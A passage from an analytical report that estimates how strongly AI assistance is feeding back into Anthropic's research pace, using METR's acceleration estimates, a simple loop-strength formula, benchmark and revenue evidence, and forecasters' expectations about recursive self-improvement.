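METR's estimate can be consistent with these low figures, even though Anthropic's progress did accelerate, because the threshold assumes fixed numbers of researchers and chips, and at Anthropic both grew. Before AI helped much, this growth was enough to offset diminishing returns and keep progress steady. Help from AI adds to the effect of this growth, so progress can speed up even if the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

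Let s be the strength of the loop, with the threshold at 1. If staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, the pace eventually settles where

new pace = old pace + s × new pace

so the new pace is 1 / (1 − s) times the old one. A loop of strength 0.5, half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires, would therefore double the pace of progress. The table works backwards from METR's estimates.

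| METR's analysis | Pace compared with before | Strength of the loop if the pace settles there |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 times | 0.09 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 0.29 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 0.47 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 times | 0.66 |

If we count only the part that METR attributes to AI, the main estimate implies a loop strength of 0.42. The 9% figure from September gives 0.56, which would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is still below the threshold.

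It does not confirm that conclusion either, because these values hold only if the pace has stopped rising. If progress is still speeding up, the loop is stronger than the table implies, and its strength could already be above 1.

The speed of the doubling is some evidence for a stronger loop. In the research equation, a loop of strength 0.56 would raise the pace to about 1.75 times its old value by the end of a year if λ is 1, but only to 1.2 times if λ is 0.3. METR found an average of 1.9 times over the whole year. Either the loop is stronger than calculated in September, or something else gave progress a one-time boost.

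### A faster trend or a single jump?

Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a push. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model may have scored so well because Anthropic raised training compute above its usual trend. Leaked information described a new tier of models larger than Opus. If size explains the jump, progress could return to a slower pace once compute is back on trend.

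Anthropic may also optimise its models more for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its scores. The writer Ramez Naam has used a similar argument to question the size of the Mythos jump, using Claude Opus to convert Anthropic's score to the scale of public results.

This objection is stronger against the level of Anthropic's scores than against their growth. If tuning to benchmarks added five points to every model's score, the trend would be just as steep without it. Tuning could create a false acceleration only if it increased around the time progress sped up.

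METR's figure of 1.4 times, which includes all developers' models, is harder to dismiss. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, and that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would mean METR's main estimate is too high. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve most of the questions.

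The best evidence against a single jump comes from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that the newer internal models are too far above that trend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

There could also have been both a jump and a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a jump at Mythos plus a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. By the formula above, a lasting rise of that size would imply a strength of about 0.39. However, the graph has so few models that several lines fit it well.

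The total revenue of an industry can grow at a rising rate even if no company's growth rate rises. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total grew faster largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. That effect will end once Anthropic makes up most of the total. Companies can still spend the extra revenue on more chips, so the revenue loop is real, but these figures do not show that it is getting stronger.

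### What forecasters expected

In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8%. If effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, a tripled rate means 1,728-fold a year. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about 15 months later, was already about halfway from the normal rate to a tripled one, though it was for one company and based on benchmark scores. By the same formula as before, progress could settle at a tripled pace with a loop of strength 0.67, so even a tripling would not require self-sustaining acceleration.

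The result surprised some close followers of the subject. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

More recent extrapolations give earlier dates. Benjamin Todd started from only half a year of Anthropic's own estimates of the work that Claude leads. He concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

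According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if each gain in capability keeps speeding up researchers, who then produce the next gain sooner. That holds only if these gains outpace diminishing returns, which requires a loop strength that is above 1 or quickly approaching it. The evidence that could settle this, such as Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress, is in the part of METR's report that Anthropic redacted.
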